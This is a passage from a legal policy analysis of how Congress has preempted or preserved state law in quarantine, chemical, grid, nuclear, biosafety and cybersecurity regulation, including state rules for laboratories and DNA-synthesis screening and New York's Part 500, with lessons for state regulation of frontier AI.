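Under the quarantine provisions of the U.S. Code, federal health officials may make rules to stop diseases from entering the country or passing between states. They may detain people only for diseases on a list that the President sets. Within the country, they may detain only infected people who are about to cross a state line or who are likely to infect someone who will. In a 2002 bioterrorism law, Congress added that these powers leave state and local law in force unless it "conflicts with an exercise of Federal authority". A federal power that has not been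 used therefore does not displace state or local law. The same rule applies to a special wartime power to detain infected people to protect troops and defence workers, even though its purpose is national defence.

Ngov (2016) doubts that state quarantine rules are this secure. She argues in the *Temple Law Review* that field or obstacle preemption could override them despite the presumption against preemption. (Obstacle preemption is a form of conflict preemption in which a state rule hinders a federal purpose, even though a person could obey both sets of rules.) The field argument is hard to reconcile with a clause that keeps state law except where it conflicts with federal law. Her obstacle argument is more plausible, because a court could well find a conflict if a state detained a traveller whom federal officials had examined and released.

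The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial companies to protect their customers' information. Its clause on state law, as now codified, displaces only state rules that are inconsistent with the act, and a rule is not inconsistent merely because it gives people more protection. This leaves room for New York's Part 500. Federal officials still have a say over stricter state rules, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau determines whether a state's protection is greater. The Federal Trade Commission had that job until Congress moved it in 2010.

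Congress debated publicly whether federal chemical-security rules should override state law. New Jersey had ordered its chemical plants to review their security in 2005, and companies wanted a single federal rule. A U.S. Senate (2006) committee report described a bill that would set a federal standard and let states go further unless the two actually conflicted. Congress instead passed a short provision in a spending bill that did not mention state law, and the Department of Homeland Security claimed the power to preempt it. Government Executive's *Final chemical security rules impose limits on state laws* (2007) reports that the department's final rules barred conflicting state and local laws. The department had admitted that its draft went too far, but environmental groups and some lawmakers objected to its claim that it could preempt state law at all. Congress then amended the statute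 so that federal authority prevails only in an "actual conflict", as the Congressional Research Service (2009) recounts. The episode took less than two years and shows that an agency may read a statute's silence as permission to preempt state law, and that Congress can correct the agency quickly when it wants to.

A later version, in section 626(b) of title 6 of the U.S. Code, kept the right of states to adopt stricter security rules. But Congress let the programme's authority expire in July 2023. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran it, can no longer inspect plants or make them carry out their security plans, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Statutes*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the results in September 2026. Its *Chemical Security* found that high-risk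 plants now manage their own risks, and that CISA's chemical-sector staff fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. The savings clause expired with the rest of the programme, but states no longer needed it because the programme had no federal security rules left to conflict with theirs.

The lapse also partly supports the competence version of the exclusivity claim. The old programme checked plant workers against the federal terrorist watchlist. CISA officials and companies told GAO that losing these checks was the most serious problem since the programme ended. A state can order a plant to put up fences or check criminal records, but it cannot open the federal watchlist to private employers. That is a good argument for a federal programme, but it doesn't show that states should stay out of the rest of chemical security, especially while no federal programme exists.

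Electricity is a closer case, because a failure in one state can black out its neighbours. Under the reliability provisions of the U.S. Code, a national body called the Electric Reliability Organization writes standards for the interconnected high-voltage grid, or "bulk-power system". States may still protect the safety and reliability of service within their borders as long as their measures are not inconsistent with a federal standard. Only New York has express permission to set rules that make its own grid more reliable, provided they don't make the grid less reliable elsewhere. This suggests that other states have less freedom to exceed the federal standards, since the exception would otherwise have little purpose.

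The statute also lets the standards body or anyone else affected ask the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to rule on a disputed state measure. FERC must decide within 90 days, and it can suspend the measure before then after consulting the state. A similar procedure could work for AI if Congress wanted states to act but feared that one state's order might cause problems in other states.

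In 2015 Congress added two purely federal powers to these arrangements. The Secretary of Energy can issue emergency orders to grid operators when the President declares a grid security emergency, which may be a cyberattack. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the Secretary can reissue it if the President renews the finding. Federal officials can also designate sensitive information about the grid, which state authorities then may not release under their own public-records laws. But the statute directs FERC to help states and companies share this information voluntarily, and the Energy Department to speed up security clearances for key company staff. Congress restricted the publication of dangerous information but left the states' wider authority over electricity in place.

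### Silence on pathogens and approval for workplaces

The bioterrorism law of 2002 also created the present statute on select agents, the listed pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only with federal registration. Federal officials approve and inspect these laboratories, and the Justice Department screens people who will handle the agents. After a dangerous release, the laboratory must tell the federal government, which alerts state and local health authorities. The statute has no clause preempting or preserving state laboratory rules.

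A court would therefore have to apply the ordinary tests, starting with the presumption from *Hillsborough*. A state requirement that laboratories report their pathogens to the state health department would very probably survive, because a laboratory can easily report to two governments. A state order to move samples to a place where federal rules forbade them would not survive. Oddly, Congress wrote a savings clause for quarantine into the same law but left one out here. The omission is weak evidence that Congress intended to exclude the states, especially on a health matter, though a developer's lawyer could argue that it was deliberate.

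Under Section 18 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, states may regulate any workplace hazard for which no federal standard exists. Once the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issues a standard, a state may regulate that hazard only under a plan that OSHA has approved. OSHA approves a plan if the state's standards and enforcement will be at least as effective as its own and the state provides enough qualified staff and money. OSHA can pay up to half of the plan's cost, continues to monitor the state, and can withdraw its approval. More than twenty states and territories have approved plans that cover private employers.

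Illinois, which had no federally approved worker-safety plan, required workers at hazardous-waste sites to train and obtain licences, partly to protect people who lived nearby. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that a state without such a plan cannot directly regulate worker safety where a federal standard exists, even if its law also protects the public.

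Section 18 also requires that any state standard applying to products that cross state lines be necessary because of local conditions and not unduly burden interstate commerce. A frontier model is such a product, and its dangers are much the same in every state. An AI statute modelled on section 18 could leave states inspecting developers' offices and enforcing federal rules, with little power to set different rules for the models themselves.

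### Clauses that remove state law

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (PREP Act) concerns medical countermeasures such as vaccines, drugs, tests and protective devices. The federal health secretary can declare a public health emergency, or a credible risk of one, and name the products covered. States then may not impose requirements on those products that differ from the federal ones, from how they are manufactured to who may administer them. The act also blocks most injury lawsuits in state and federal courts. Injured people can apply to a federal compensation fund, but can sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

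The federal health department used this power in 2020, when it announced that pharmacists could order and give COVID-19 tests even where state licensing law forbade it. States could still close schools and limit gatherings, because a PREP Act declaration displaces state law only on countermeasures. Congress removed state authority where a local rule could hold up the supply of a vaccine that everyone needed. The same reasoning could support federal control over the release of an AI system that defends hospitals or designs antidotes, but it gives much less support for freeing developers from requirements to report dangers.

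The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies monitor their networks, defend them, and share threat details with the government and each other, and it protects them from lawsuits for doing so. It overrides state laws that restrict or expressly regulate these activities, so a state cannot forbid a bank from sending the details of an attack to federal officials. But the act does not generally require companies to secure their networks, and it does not preempt state laws that do. A state may use the threat details companies share with it to help write cybersecurity rules, but not to punish a company for lawful conduct.

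This exclusion is also temporary, because the override of state law lapses when the federal law does. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the law lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again early in 2026. One obstacle to a long renewal was Senator Rand Paul, who wanted changes to protect free speech. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the latest extension ends on 11 December 2026, though a defence bill that has passed the House would renew the law through 2035.

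The information-sharing law also shows how little Congress has to regulate in order to preempt state law. Under *Murphy v. NCAA*, a valid preemption clause has to regulate private actors, but giving them a federal right can be enough. The Court's example was the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which it read as giving airlines a right to set their fares and routes free of state control. Congress could try the same for AI by giving developers a right to train and sell models without state safety rules. Bullock accepts that such deregulatory preemption can be wise, but points out that the airline law covered only "rates, routes, or services" and left states their laws on pilots' licences, airport zoning and airlines' liability for damaged luggage. A right covering every aspect of AI development would be far broader.

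### Nuclear safety

Nuclear power is the best precedent for the claim that regulation of a catastrophic technology should be exclusively federal. Nuclear technology began as a government monopoly under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and a 1954 act let private companies build reactors under federal licences. Safety concerns grew after a fatal reactor accident in Idaho in 1961 and a partial meltdown in Michigan in 1966. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) treat nuclear power as a clear case of Congress centralising a subject for the sake of expertise. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear site, and Fu and Phillips-Robins doubt that most state agencies could do comparable work.

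The Supreme Court described how far the exclusion goes in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). In 1976 California had stopped the construction of new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. The Court held that the federal government "has occupied the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from the limited powers it had expressly given to the states. A state could not regulate the construction or operation of a reactor for safety reasons, even with rules that matched the federal ones. The Court still upheld California's law because it accepted the state's explanation that the waste problem could make nuclear power unreliable and expensive, and states had always made the decisions about the need for power plants and their cost.

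In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court let state law punish a nuclear company through damages, even though states could not regulate nuclear safety. Plutonium from a fuel plant in Oklahoma had contaminated Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst there, and her apartment. She died in a car crash soon afterwards, and her estate sued under state law. A jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages. The company argued that punishing it for unsafe practices amounted to regulating nuclear safety. The argument was reasonable, since a large enough penalty would change how any company runs its plant, but the Court rejected it by five votes to four. It found that Congress had expected injured people to keep their remedies under state law and was willing to tolerate the tension with federal control of safety. If Congress copied the nuclear model for AI, people could still be able to sue under state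 law after a disaster, even though states could not set safety rules.

*Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) limited the exclusion further. Virginia bans uranium mining, and a company that wanted to mine a deposit there argued that the real reason for the ban was fear of radiation from later processing, which the NRC regulates. The Court upheld the ban six to three because the Atomic Energy Act leaves mining on private land to the states. The six justices disagreed on whether courts should examine a legislature's motives. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three of them, said that a company must identify the provision of the Constitution or of a federal statute that displaces the state law, and that "some brooding federal interest" is not enough. A majority of the Court adopted this passage the following year in *Kansas v. Garcia*.

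Congress has also returned part of nuclear regulation to the states. Since 1959, the NRC and its predecessor have been able to sign agreements with governors that transfer the licensing of certain radioactive materials to their states. The governor must certify that the state's programme is adequate, and the NRC must find it adequate and compatible with its own. About forty states have signed, and these Agreement States issue most of the country's licences for radioactive materials, such as the sources hospitals use to treat cancer and builders use to inspect welds. A terrorist could use some of the stronger sources in a dirty bomb. The NRC keeps control of reactors, larger quantities of nuclear fuel and rules to protect national security, and it can end an agreement if a state does the job badly.

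Even the strongest precedent leaves economic decisions, lawsuits, mining and a large share of licensing to the states. States would still lose significant authority if Congress treated AI the same way. A state could perhaps refuse a new data centre because of its electricity demand, but laws that require developers to publish safety plans would probably be preempted because their purpose is safety.

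When the federal government excluded the states from regulating nuclear safety, it also licensed each reactor and put inspectors on the site. Frontier AI developers work under no comparable federal licence, and private companies built their industry rather than a government monopoly. Anyone who cites nuclear safety as a reason to exclude the states from regulating AI should also say whether Congress ought to create an AI regulator with powers like the NRC's.

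### Limits on federal health agencies

Federal agencies cannot step in where Congress has not clearly given them the power. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped landlords across the country from evicting many tenants who could not pay, reasoning that evicted people would move in with others and spread COVID-19. It relied on the quarantine statute, which authorises inspection, fumigation, the destruction of infected goods and "other measures" that officials judge necessary. Congress extended the order to 31 January 2021, and after that the CDC extended it alone. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court voted six to three to let landlords resume evictions. It read "other measures" to mean those that directly stop the spread of disease, like the examples in the list. It also required very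 clear language from Congress before an agency could take over landlord-tenant relations, which state law ordinarily governs.

The Court applied similar reasoning in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022). OSHA had ordered employers with at least 100 workers to require vaccination or weekly tests, a rule that covered about 84 million people. The Court blocked it, six to three, because Congress had given OSHA power over workplace dangers and not over public health in general. It added that OSHA could regulate researchers who work with the virus. On the same day, it let a vaccination rule for staff at hospitals and other health facilities take effect, because Congress had authorised the health secretary to attach conditions to the federal money those facilities receive.

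Both rulings came in emergency proceedings, and neither concerned preemption. They matter for AI because they leave a gap in federal authority. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the CDC could use its quarantine powers on infected travellers, but it would have great difficulty using the same statute to control the developer. OSHA could perhaps protect the developer's own laboratory staff. A federal agency would need a statute that clearly authorizes it to issue anything like a general safety rule for frontier models, whereas a state legislature already has police power.

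### Why Congress's choices vary

The size of the danger does not explain which statutes exclude the states. GAO warns that an attack using the chemicals at some high-risk plants could have effects equal to a nuclear explosion, and it reports that 89 million people lived or worked near such plants in 2025. Yet Congress let states set stricter security rules for chemical plants while barring them from setting safety rules for reactors. A connection with terrorism or national defence does not explain the exclusions either, as the wartime quarantine clause shows.

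Fu and Phillips-Robins offer a better explanation, based on the history of several technologies. They find that Congress usually preempts state law to stop conflicting rules from dividing a national industry, to keep one state's rule from spreading to the rest, or to use federal expertise. Congress rarely takes over a whole subject, and it usually replaces the state rules with a federal one. This fits most of the nine statutes reasonably well. A vaccine maker needs one label and a reactor needs expert inspectors, whereas a chemical plant stays in one place and can operate under a stricter local rule. The explanation doesn't fully account for New York's special electricity clause, which probably resulted as much from good lobbying as from any theory of government.

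On these criteria, AI development resembles the subjects that Congress has made federal more than many defenders of state power would like. A developer sells the same model in every state, and testing it for weapons knowledge takes rare skills. Fu and Phillips-Robins therefore think that the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development and for extreme risks such as chemical and biological weapons. A member of Congress could fairly cite the nuclear and vaccine statutes to support a federal AI law.

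A court deciding a case today could not use them in that way, because Congress has made no such choice for frontier models. If Congress did choose to exclude the states, it would have reason to guard against a lapse in the federal safety duties. The chemical and information-sharing laws both lapsed because Congress did not renew them in time. If the safety duties in a federal AI law expired while a permanent ban on state rules remained, developers would have no specific safety duties to either government.

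## State and local rules for laboratories, DNA synthesis and infectious disease

Federal law leaves states much room to regulate laboratories, because most federal laboratory rules apply only to certain pathogens or to institutions that take federal money. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that no single federal law governs biosafety (preventing accidental infections and releases) and biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse). Only the federal rules on select agents carry enforceable legal penalties. Other federal oversight relies on guidance, grant conditions and self-governance.

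### The federal baseline and its gaps

The select agent list had 68 pathogens and toxins in August 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). In 2022, 234 organisations and 8,516 people were on the register. Federal officials must approve each organisation's safety, security and incident plans, and the federal health department's inspector general can fine violators.

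A laboratory that works only with pathogens that are not select agents does not have to register, even if the work is just as dangerous. American laboratories use four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for microbes that may cause serious or lethal disease if inhaled, and level 4 is for agents that are often fatal and have no vaccine or treatment. In 2022 the registered organisations included 187 with level 3 laboratories and eight with level 4. The true totals may be higher, because these figures exclude unregistered laboratories. The federal manual that defines the levels is advisory, and each institution decides which level a project needs.

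The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has separate guidelines for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA. An institution that takes NIH money for such work must follow them, sometimes even in projects that NIH doesn't fund. A company funded only by investors doesn't have to follow them.

The newest federal policies have the same gap. Executive Order 14292, issued on 5 May 2025, gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the government's policy on risky pathogen research. That policy was due to take effect on 6 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement took more than fourteen months.

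The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could seriously harm society by making a biological agent more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread or resist treatment. Institutions that take federal life-sciences money must also report such work when someone else pays for it. Those without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent procedures, although they may lose future grants if they refuse. According to a footnote, stopping this research at all American organisations would take further legislation. The policy also does not restrict most purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents.

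The executive order also called for new rules on DNA synthesis. Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them, and some laboratories own benchtop machines that can make it. Screening means checking each order for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checking that the customer is legitimate. Screening matters for AI because a pathogen designed with an AI model exists only as a file until someone makes the DNA.

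The White House issued the new screening policy on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes how it works. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding must buy DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software verified by a federal standards agency, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening.

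### Local permits and state laboratory rules

Six state and local rules in effect in 2025 cover parts of this gap. The oldest is in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and residents worried about what might escape. NIH had just published the first version of its guidelines, but they applied only to researchers it funded. The city council put a moratorium on the riskier experiments and asked a board of local residents to study the question. In February 1977, on the board's advice, the council passed an ordinance that made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including private companies. Recombinant DNA work in Cambridge now requires a permit, city health staff inspect the laboratories, and the ordinance forbids work at biosafety level 4.

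Congress considered extending the guidelines to private laboratories that year. Scientists and universities lobbied for a clause to preempt stricter local rules such as Cambridge's, but none of the bills passed. The biotechnology company Biogen set up in Cambridge a few years later, and the city became one of the world's main centres of the industry. The ordinance evidently didn't prevent that success, though it probably contributed little to it.

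Boston began to regulate laboratories in 2006, after three researchers at Boston University caught tularaemia, a bacterial disease, and the university was slow to report the cases. The Boston Public Health Commission requires permits for recombinant DNA work and for any laboratory at biosafety level 3 or 4, regardless of who funds the laboratory's research. A laboratory's safety committee must include members of the public. The commission inspects laboratories and can suspend permits.

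A 2022 experiment at Boston University shows what local review can add. Researchers put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the coronavirus, after the university's safety committee and the city commission had approved the work. The federal institute that funded some of the team's research said afterwards that it had not known about the experiment. The university replied that it had paid for the work itself and so had no duty to tell the institute. The city commission was apparently the only government body that reviewed the experiment beforehand, though its approval doesn't prove good judgment, since some scientists thought the experiment was too dangerous to do.

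California regulates laboratories as workplaces under its standard on aerosol-transmissible diseases (title 8, section 5199 of the state's regulations), which took effect in 2009 and also covers hospitals, jails and other employers. The laboratory rules apply to a pathogen if it is on the state's list, if the federal manual or the laboratory's own biosafety officer recommends biosafety level 3 or above for it, or if it is new or unknown. The employer must appoint the biosafety officer, write a biosafety plan, train staff every year, check safety equipment and have a way to report escapes to the local health officer. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, enforces the standard.

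California's standard for airborne pathogens in laboratories is broader than the select agent list because it covers new pathogens, which would include an engineered microbe that no government had ever listed. There is no equivalent federal standard, and California can set its own because it has a federally approved worker-safety plan. The weak point is inspection, because a laboratory needs no permit under the standard and Cal/OSHA may not know that it exists. The standard also protects only employees, so it does not cover someone who works alone in a garage.

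North Carolina and Maryland set up registries of dangerous biological agents in 2001 and 2002, around the time of the anthrax letters. Anyone in either state who holds a listed agent must report it to the state health department. When the states created the registries, federal law required laboratories to register if they shipped select agents, but not if they only kept them. Congress extended the requirement to possession in 2002, and since the state lists largely follow the federal one, the registries now mostly give state officials information that federal officials already have. That information still helps a health department respond to a fire or a theft, but the registries add little about pathogens outside the federal list.

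A 2023 Florida law goes furthest in one respect, by banning research in the state that is reasonably likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, a microbe that someone has made more transmissible or more virulent. The ban applies to public and private laboratories. Researchers who apply for state or local money must disclose whether their work meets the definition. The state health department can ask a court to stop a violation, but the law creates no inspectors. A Wisconsin bill with a similar aim failed.

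The ban is a problem for the constitutional version of the exclusivity claim. Florida has imposed a restriction within its borders that the White House says it cannot impose nationally without a new statute. No court has ruled on the ban, so it is evidence of state practice but does not settle the law. It may also have had little practical effect if few laboratories in Florida wanted to do such work. Even so, it is a state rule meant to prevent a pandemic that would spread beyond Florida.

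Cambridge and California also show how a city or state can regulate a technical subject without much expertise of its own. Federal experts wrote the guidelines and the manual, and the state and local rules made their advice binding on people the federal government had left out.

### DNA synthesis companies

California has tried the same approach with companies that make DNA. This is the closest biological parallel to a state law on AI developers, because a synthesis company sells to customers nationwide and the harm would come from what a customer does with the product.

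The first attempt was Assembly Bill 70 in 2021. It would have required synthesis companies and makers of benchtop machines to join the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol, or to satisfy the state health department that their screening was at least as good. From 2025, anyone who received state resources could have bought only from such suppliers, according to Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation. An earlier version, in LegiScan's *Gene synthesis providers* (2021), applied this purchasing rule even to suppliers that did not operate in California. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, supported the bill in *Testimony of Gigi Gronvall on AB70 “Gene Synthesis Providers”* (2021). The final votes were 35 to 0 in the Senate and 67 to 0 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *Gene synthesis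 providers*.

The governor vetoed it. In his veto message, Newsom (2021) objected that the bill would have made the health department collect fees from companies before its programme existed, and that the state should decide on new spending in its annual budget. He also questioned whether "a patchwork of state and federal regulations on biosecurity" was the best answer to "an issue of international magnitude". Opponents of state AI laws now make a similar argument. Newsom's objection was about policy, and he did not claim that California lacked the power to act.

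Five years later, on 30 September 2026, Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1864, which the Assembly had passed by 77 votes to 0. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), avoids both of his earlier objections. It sets up no state programme and takes its standard from the federal screening framework of 2024. A company may not make in California, or sell or deliver to a customer there, any DNA that the framework covers unless it follows the framework and says so on a public website. The same rule applies to benchtop DNA synthesisers. Anything the framework says a company "should" do is mandatory under the California law. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million for a violation that lasts a year.

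Until then, California had addressed the issue through its own purchasing. CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) notes that existing law requires the California State University, and asks the University of California, to develop guidance on buying from responsible suppliers. The new law puts the duty on suppliers and covers sales to any customer in the state, whether or not public money is involved. It should take effect in January 2027 because it is not an urgency measure.

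The rule on sales looks safe under *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. It treats Californian and outside suppliers alike, and it applies to outside suppliers only if they choose to serve customers in California. A company in Boston doesn't have to follow the framework for an order from Texas, but it may prefer to screen all its orders the same way, so California's rule could also protect Texans.

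A more practical problem is that the law adopts the framework as revised in September 2024, and no later federal version counts unless the legislature amends the law. This stops a president from weakening California's rule by editing a federal document, which may be why legislators chose it. But five weeks after Newsom signed the bill, the White House replaced the framework. A supplier with both federally funded customers and private customers in California must now prepare for two sets of rules. The two don't appear to conflict, because a company can follow the older framework and also meet the stricter new policy, but they create the kind of duplication that Newsom worried about in 2021.

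The federal and California rules also differ in how violations would be found. Under the new federal policy, government experts test the screening software and the suppliers. California relies on a company's public statement about itself, which no state agency is responsible for checking. The attorney general would probably learn of a violation only through a tip from a rival or an employee, or after a disaster.

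In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who works in the industry, argues for a national rule. He credits California for acting but says a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to evade. He is right about evasion, since someone in Nevada can order from a supplier that doesn't screen and drive the DNA to Los Angeles. He also warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so it no longer resembles the original, or help a buyer split it into pieces that each look harmless. A company that sees only its own orders can't detect a buyer who spreads the pieces across several suppliers, and a single state would also have difficulty doing so.

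Bills in Congress would close the gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require all synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the new Congress. If no federal law has passed by 2027, privately funded buyers in California will then have some protection that similar buyers elsewhere may lack.

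### Reporting, quarantine and emergency powers

If a pathogen escapes, state law usually imposes the first legal duties. Every state has a list of diseases that doctors and clinical laboratories must report to the health department, some of them immediately and by telephone. Local officials can then interview the patient, trace contacts and look for a common source. The duty to report starts with the diagnosis, so it applies even before anyone knows that a laboratory or an attacker caused the outbreak. The lists differ from state to state, and an engineered disease might not be on any of them. Many states therefore also require reports of unusual diseases and clusters of illness.

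Health officers can also isolate people who are ill and quarantine those who may have caught a disease but are not yet ill. An officer usually issues a written order and can ask a court to enforce it. The person can challenge the order and, in most states, is entitled to a hearing.

In 2014, New Jersey held the nurse Kaci Hickox for about three days in a tent outside a hospital when she returned from treating Ebola patients in Sierra Leone, although she had no symptoms that officials could confirm. She then went home to Maine, where officials asked a court to keep her away from other people. The judge refused because she was not infectious, and ordered only that she accept monitoring and coordinate her travel with health officials. New Jersey's treatment of her shows that a state can use its power badly, but nobody thought the two states or the Maine court lacked authority to deal with a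 danger that had come from abroad.

A declaration of emergency gives a governor wider powers for a limited time. The governor can usually suspend regulations, move money and staff, and close or take over buildings. Many states have revised their emergency laws since 2001, often borrowing from a model act that public-health lawyers drafted after that year's September 11 and anthrax attacks.

Since 2021, legislatures in more than half the states have cut back these powers, mostly in reaction to COVID-19 restrictions. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that a governor's disaster declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Kentucky set a 30-day limit on many emergency orders. Ohio's legislature overrode a veto to give itself the power to cancel state health orders. In Florida, an emergency order by a city or county expires after seven days, and local officials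 can extend it to a total of no more than 42 days. In 2025, Idaho barred most businesses and public bodies from requiring a vaccine or other medical treatment, even outside emergencies.

Some of these limits are defensible, since a governor who rules by emergency order for a year has taken over much of the legislature's job. They also confirm that the power belongs to the states, because a legislature can only limit power the state has. But they weaken the premise that states can do the work well enough. A slow epidemic may outlast a 21-day declaration, and a divided legislature may not renew it. The federal government could not simply take over the response, since its quarantine powers are narrow and it cannot order state officials to act.

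Other states have tried to do more by working together. In June 2025 the federal health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all the outside experts who advised the CDC on vaccines. In September, California, Oregon and Washington announced the West Coast Health Alliance, which Hawaii soon joined, and the alliance published its own vaccine recommendations that month. Several north-eastern states and New York City formed a similar group. In October, the governors of fourteen states and Guam launched the Governors Public Health Alliance to share information on outbreaks, prepare for emergencies and coordinate vaccine policy.

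The recommendations can have legal effect because states license pharmacists and regulate many health insurers. California passed a law that September so that its vaccine rules would no longer depend on the federal committee. The alliances can't bind their members, so they don't need the consent of Congress, which the Constitution requires for agreements that would increase states' power at federal expense. They partly address the complaint about patchworks, since fifteen governors can adopt one policy without Congress. But all fifteen were Democrats, so the alliance may widen the differences between its members and the rest of the country.

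### One laboratory in two states

Suppose a company with ten employees and no government funding grows drug-resistant tuberculosis to test new medicines. Tuberculosis spreads through the air and can kill, and laboratories usually culture it at biosafety level 3, but it is not a select agent. The table compares the company's duties in California with its duties in a state that has no laboratory rule and where federal OSHA regulates private workplaces.

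| Duty | California | State without its own rule |
|---|---|---|
| Register the pathogen | None | None |
| Get a permit for the research | No statewide duty | None |
| Follow the NIH Guidelines | None | None |
| Follow the July 2026 federal research policy | Encouraged, for research within its definitions | Encouraged, for research within its definitions |
| Protect employees | Detailed rules for airborne pathogens | General federal duty to remove serious known hazards |
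| Write a biosafety plan and appoint a biosafety officer | Yes | No specific duty |
| Have a way to report an escape to health officials | Yes | No specific duty |
| Report an employee's tuberculosis | Yes, by the doctor and the clinical laboratory | Yes, by the doctor and the clinical laboratory |
| Buy DNA from a supplier that screens | No duty on the buyer; the supplier must follow the 2024 framework from 2027 | None |

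Some federal rules apply in both places. The company needs a federal permit to import the bacteria and must follow federal packaging rules when it ships them. Keeping them as a weapon would be a federal crime. None of these rules requires anyone to visit the laboratory and check that its ventilation works.

In Boston the company would need a permit and would be inspected. In Maryland or North Carolina it could probably leave the bacteria off the state registry, because tuberculosis is not on the federal list that the registries follow. Florida's ban would affect the company only if it tried to make the bacteria more dangerous.

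State coverage is therefore very uneven. Every state requires doctors to report dangerous diseases and can quarantine people, but most appear to have no permit, registry or routine inspection for a private research laboratory like this one. The six laboratory rules are good evidence that states and cities are allowed to regulate biological dangers, but not that they generally do so before anyone falls ill. Even in California, officials would often learn of such a laboratory only through a complaint, an accident or, as in the town of Reedley in 2022, chance.

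## State cybersecurity rules for banks, hospitals and water systems

A state-chartered bank or an insurer needs a state's permission to operate, unlike most private laboratories. New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) has used its licensing power since 2017 to impose Part 500, the cybersecurity regulation that Bores took as a precedent for the RAISE Act. Part 500 is probably the clearest American example of a state telling companies, many of them based elsewhere, how to defend against attackers who may be anywhere. DFS publishes its settlements, so outsiders can check whether it enforces the rule.

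### What Part 500 requires

Most of the current text of Part 500, New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies, is in the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023). The rule applies to anyone who holds, or should hold, a licence, charter or similar permission under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws, even if other government agencies also regulate them. It covers state-chartered banks, insurers, mortgage lenders and money transmitters. Epstein Becker Green's *NYDFS Cybersecurity Crackdown* also lists health maintenance organisations and the New York branches of foreign banks. National banks hold federal charters, so the rule doesn't apply to them unless they also have a DFS licence.

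A company must first carry out a risk assessment, identifying what could go wrong with its computer systems and estimating how serious each risk is. It must then design its security programme to match. The assessment covers risks to customers, other organisations and critical infrastructure as well as to the company itself. The company must review it at least once a year, and whenever a change in its business or technology materially changes the risk.

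Each company must appoint a chief information security officer (CISO), who runs the programme and reports to the board in writing at least once a year. The CISO may work for an outside firm, but the company stays responsible. Directors must understand cybersecurity well enough to supervise management, using advisers if necessary, and must confirm that the programme has enough resources.

Once a year, a qualified tester must try to break into the company's systems from both inside and outside. The company must also scan for weaknesses, fix the riskiest ones first, rehearse its response to an attack and check that it can restore its data from backups. Anyone who logs in to its systems must use multi-factor authentication, which requires two different proofs of identity, such as a password and a physical token. The chief information security officer can give written approval for an alternative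 that is about as secure.

The company has 72 hours to notify DFS after determining that a "cybersecurity incident" has happened at the company, an affiliate or an outside supplier. An attack that affects the company counts as an incident in any of these cases:

- the company must report it to another government or supervisory body;
- it is reasonably likely to cause material harm to a material part of normal operations;
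- ransomware has reached a material part of the company's systems.

A company that pays an extortionist must tell DFS within 24 hours. Within 30 days it must explain in writing why it had to pay, which alternatives it considered and how it checked that the payment was legal.

By 15 April each year, the company's highest-ranking executive and its CISO must sign either a certification that the company materially complied with Part 500 during the previous year or an admission that it did not. An admission must list the sections the company failed to meet and give a timetable for complying with them. The company must keep the supporting records for five years.

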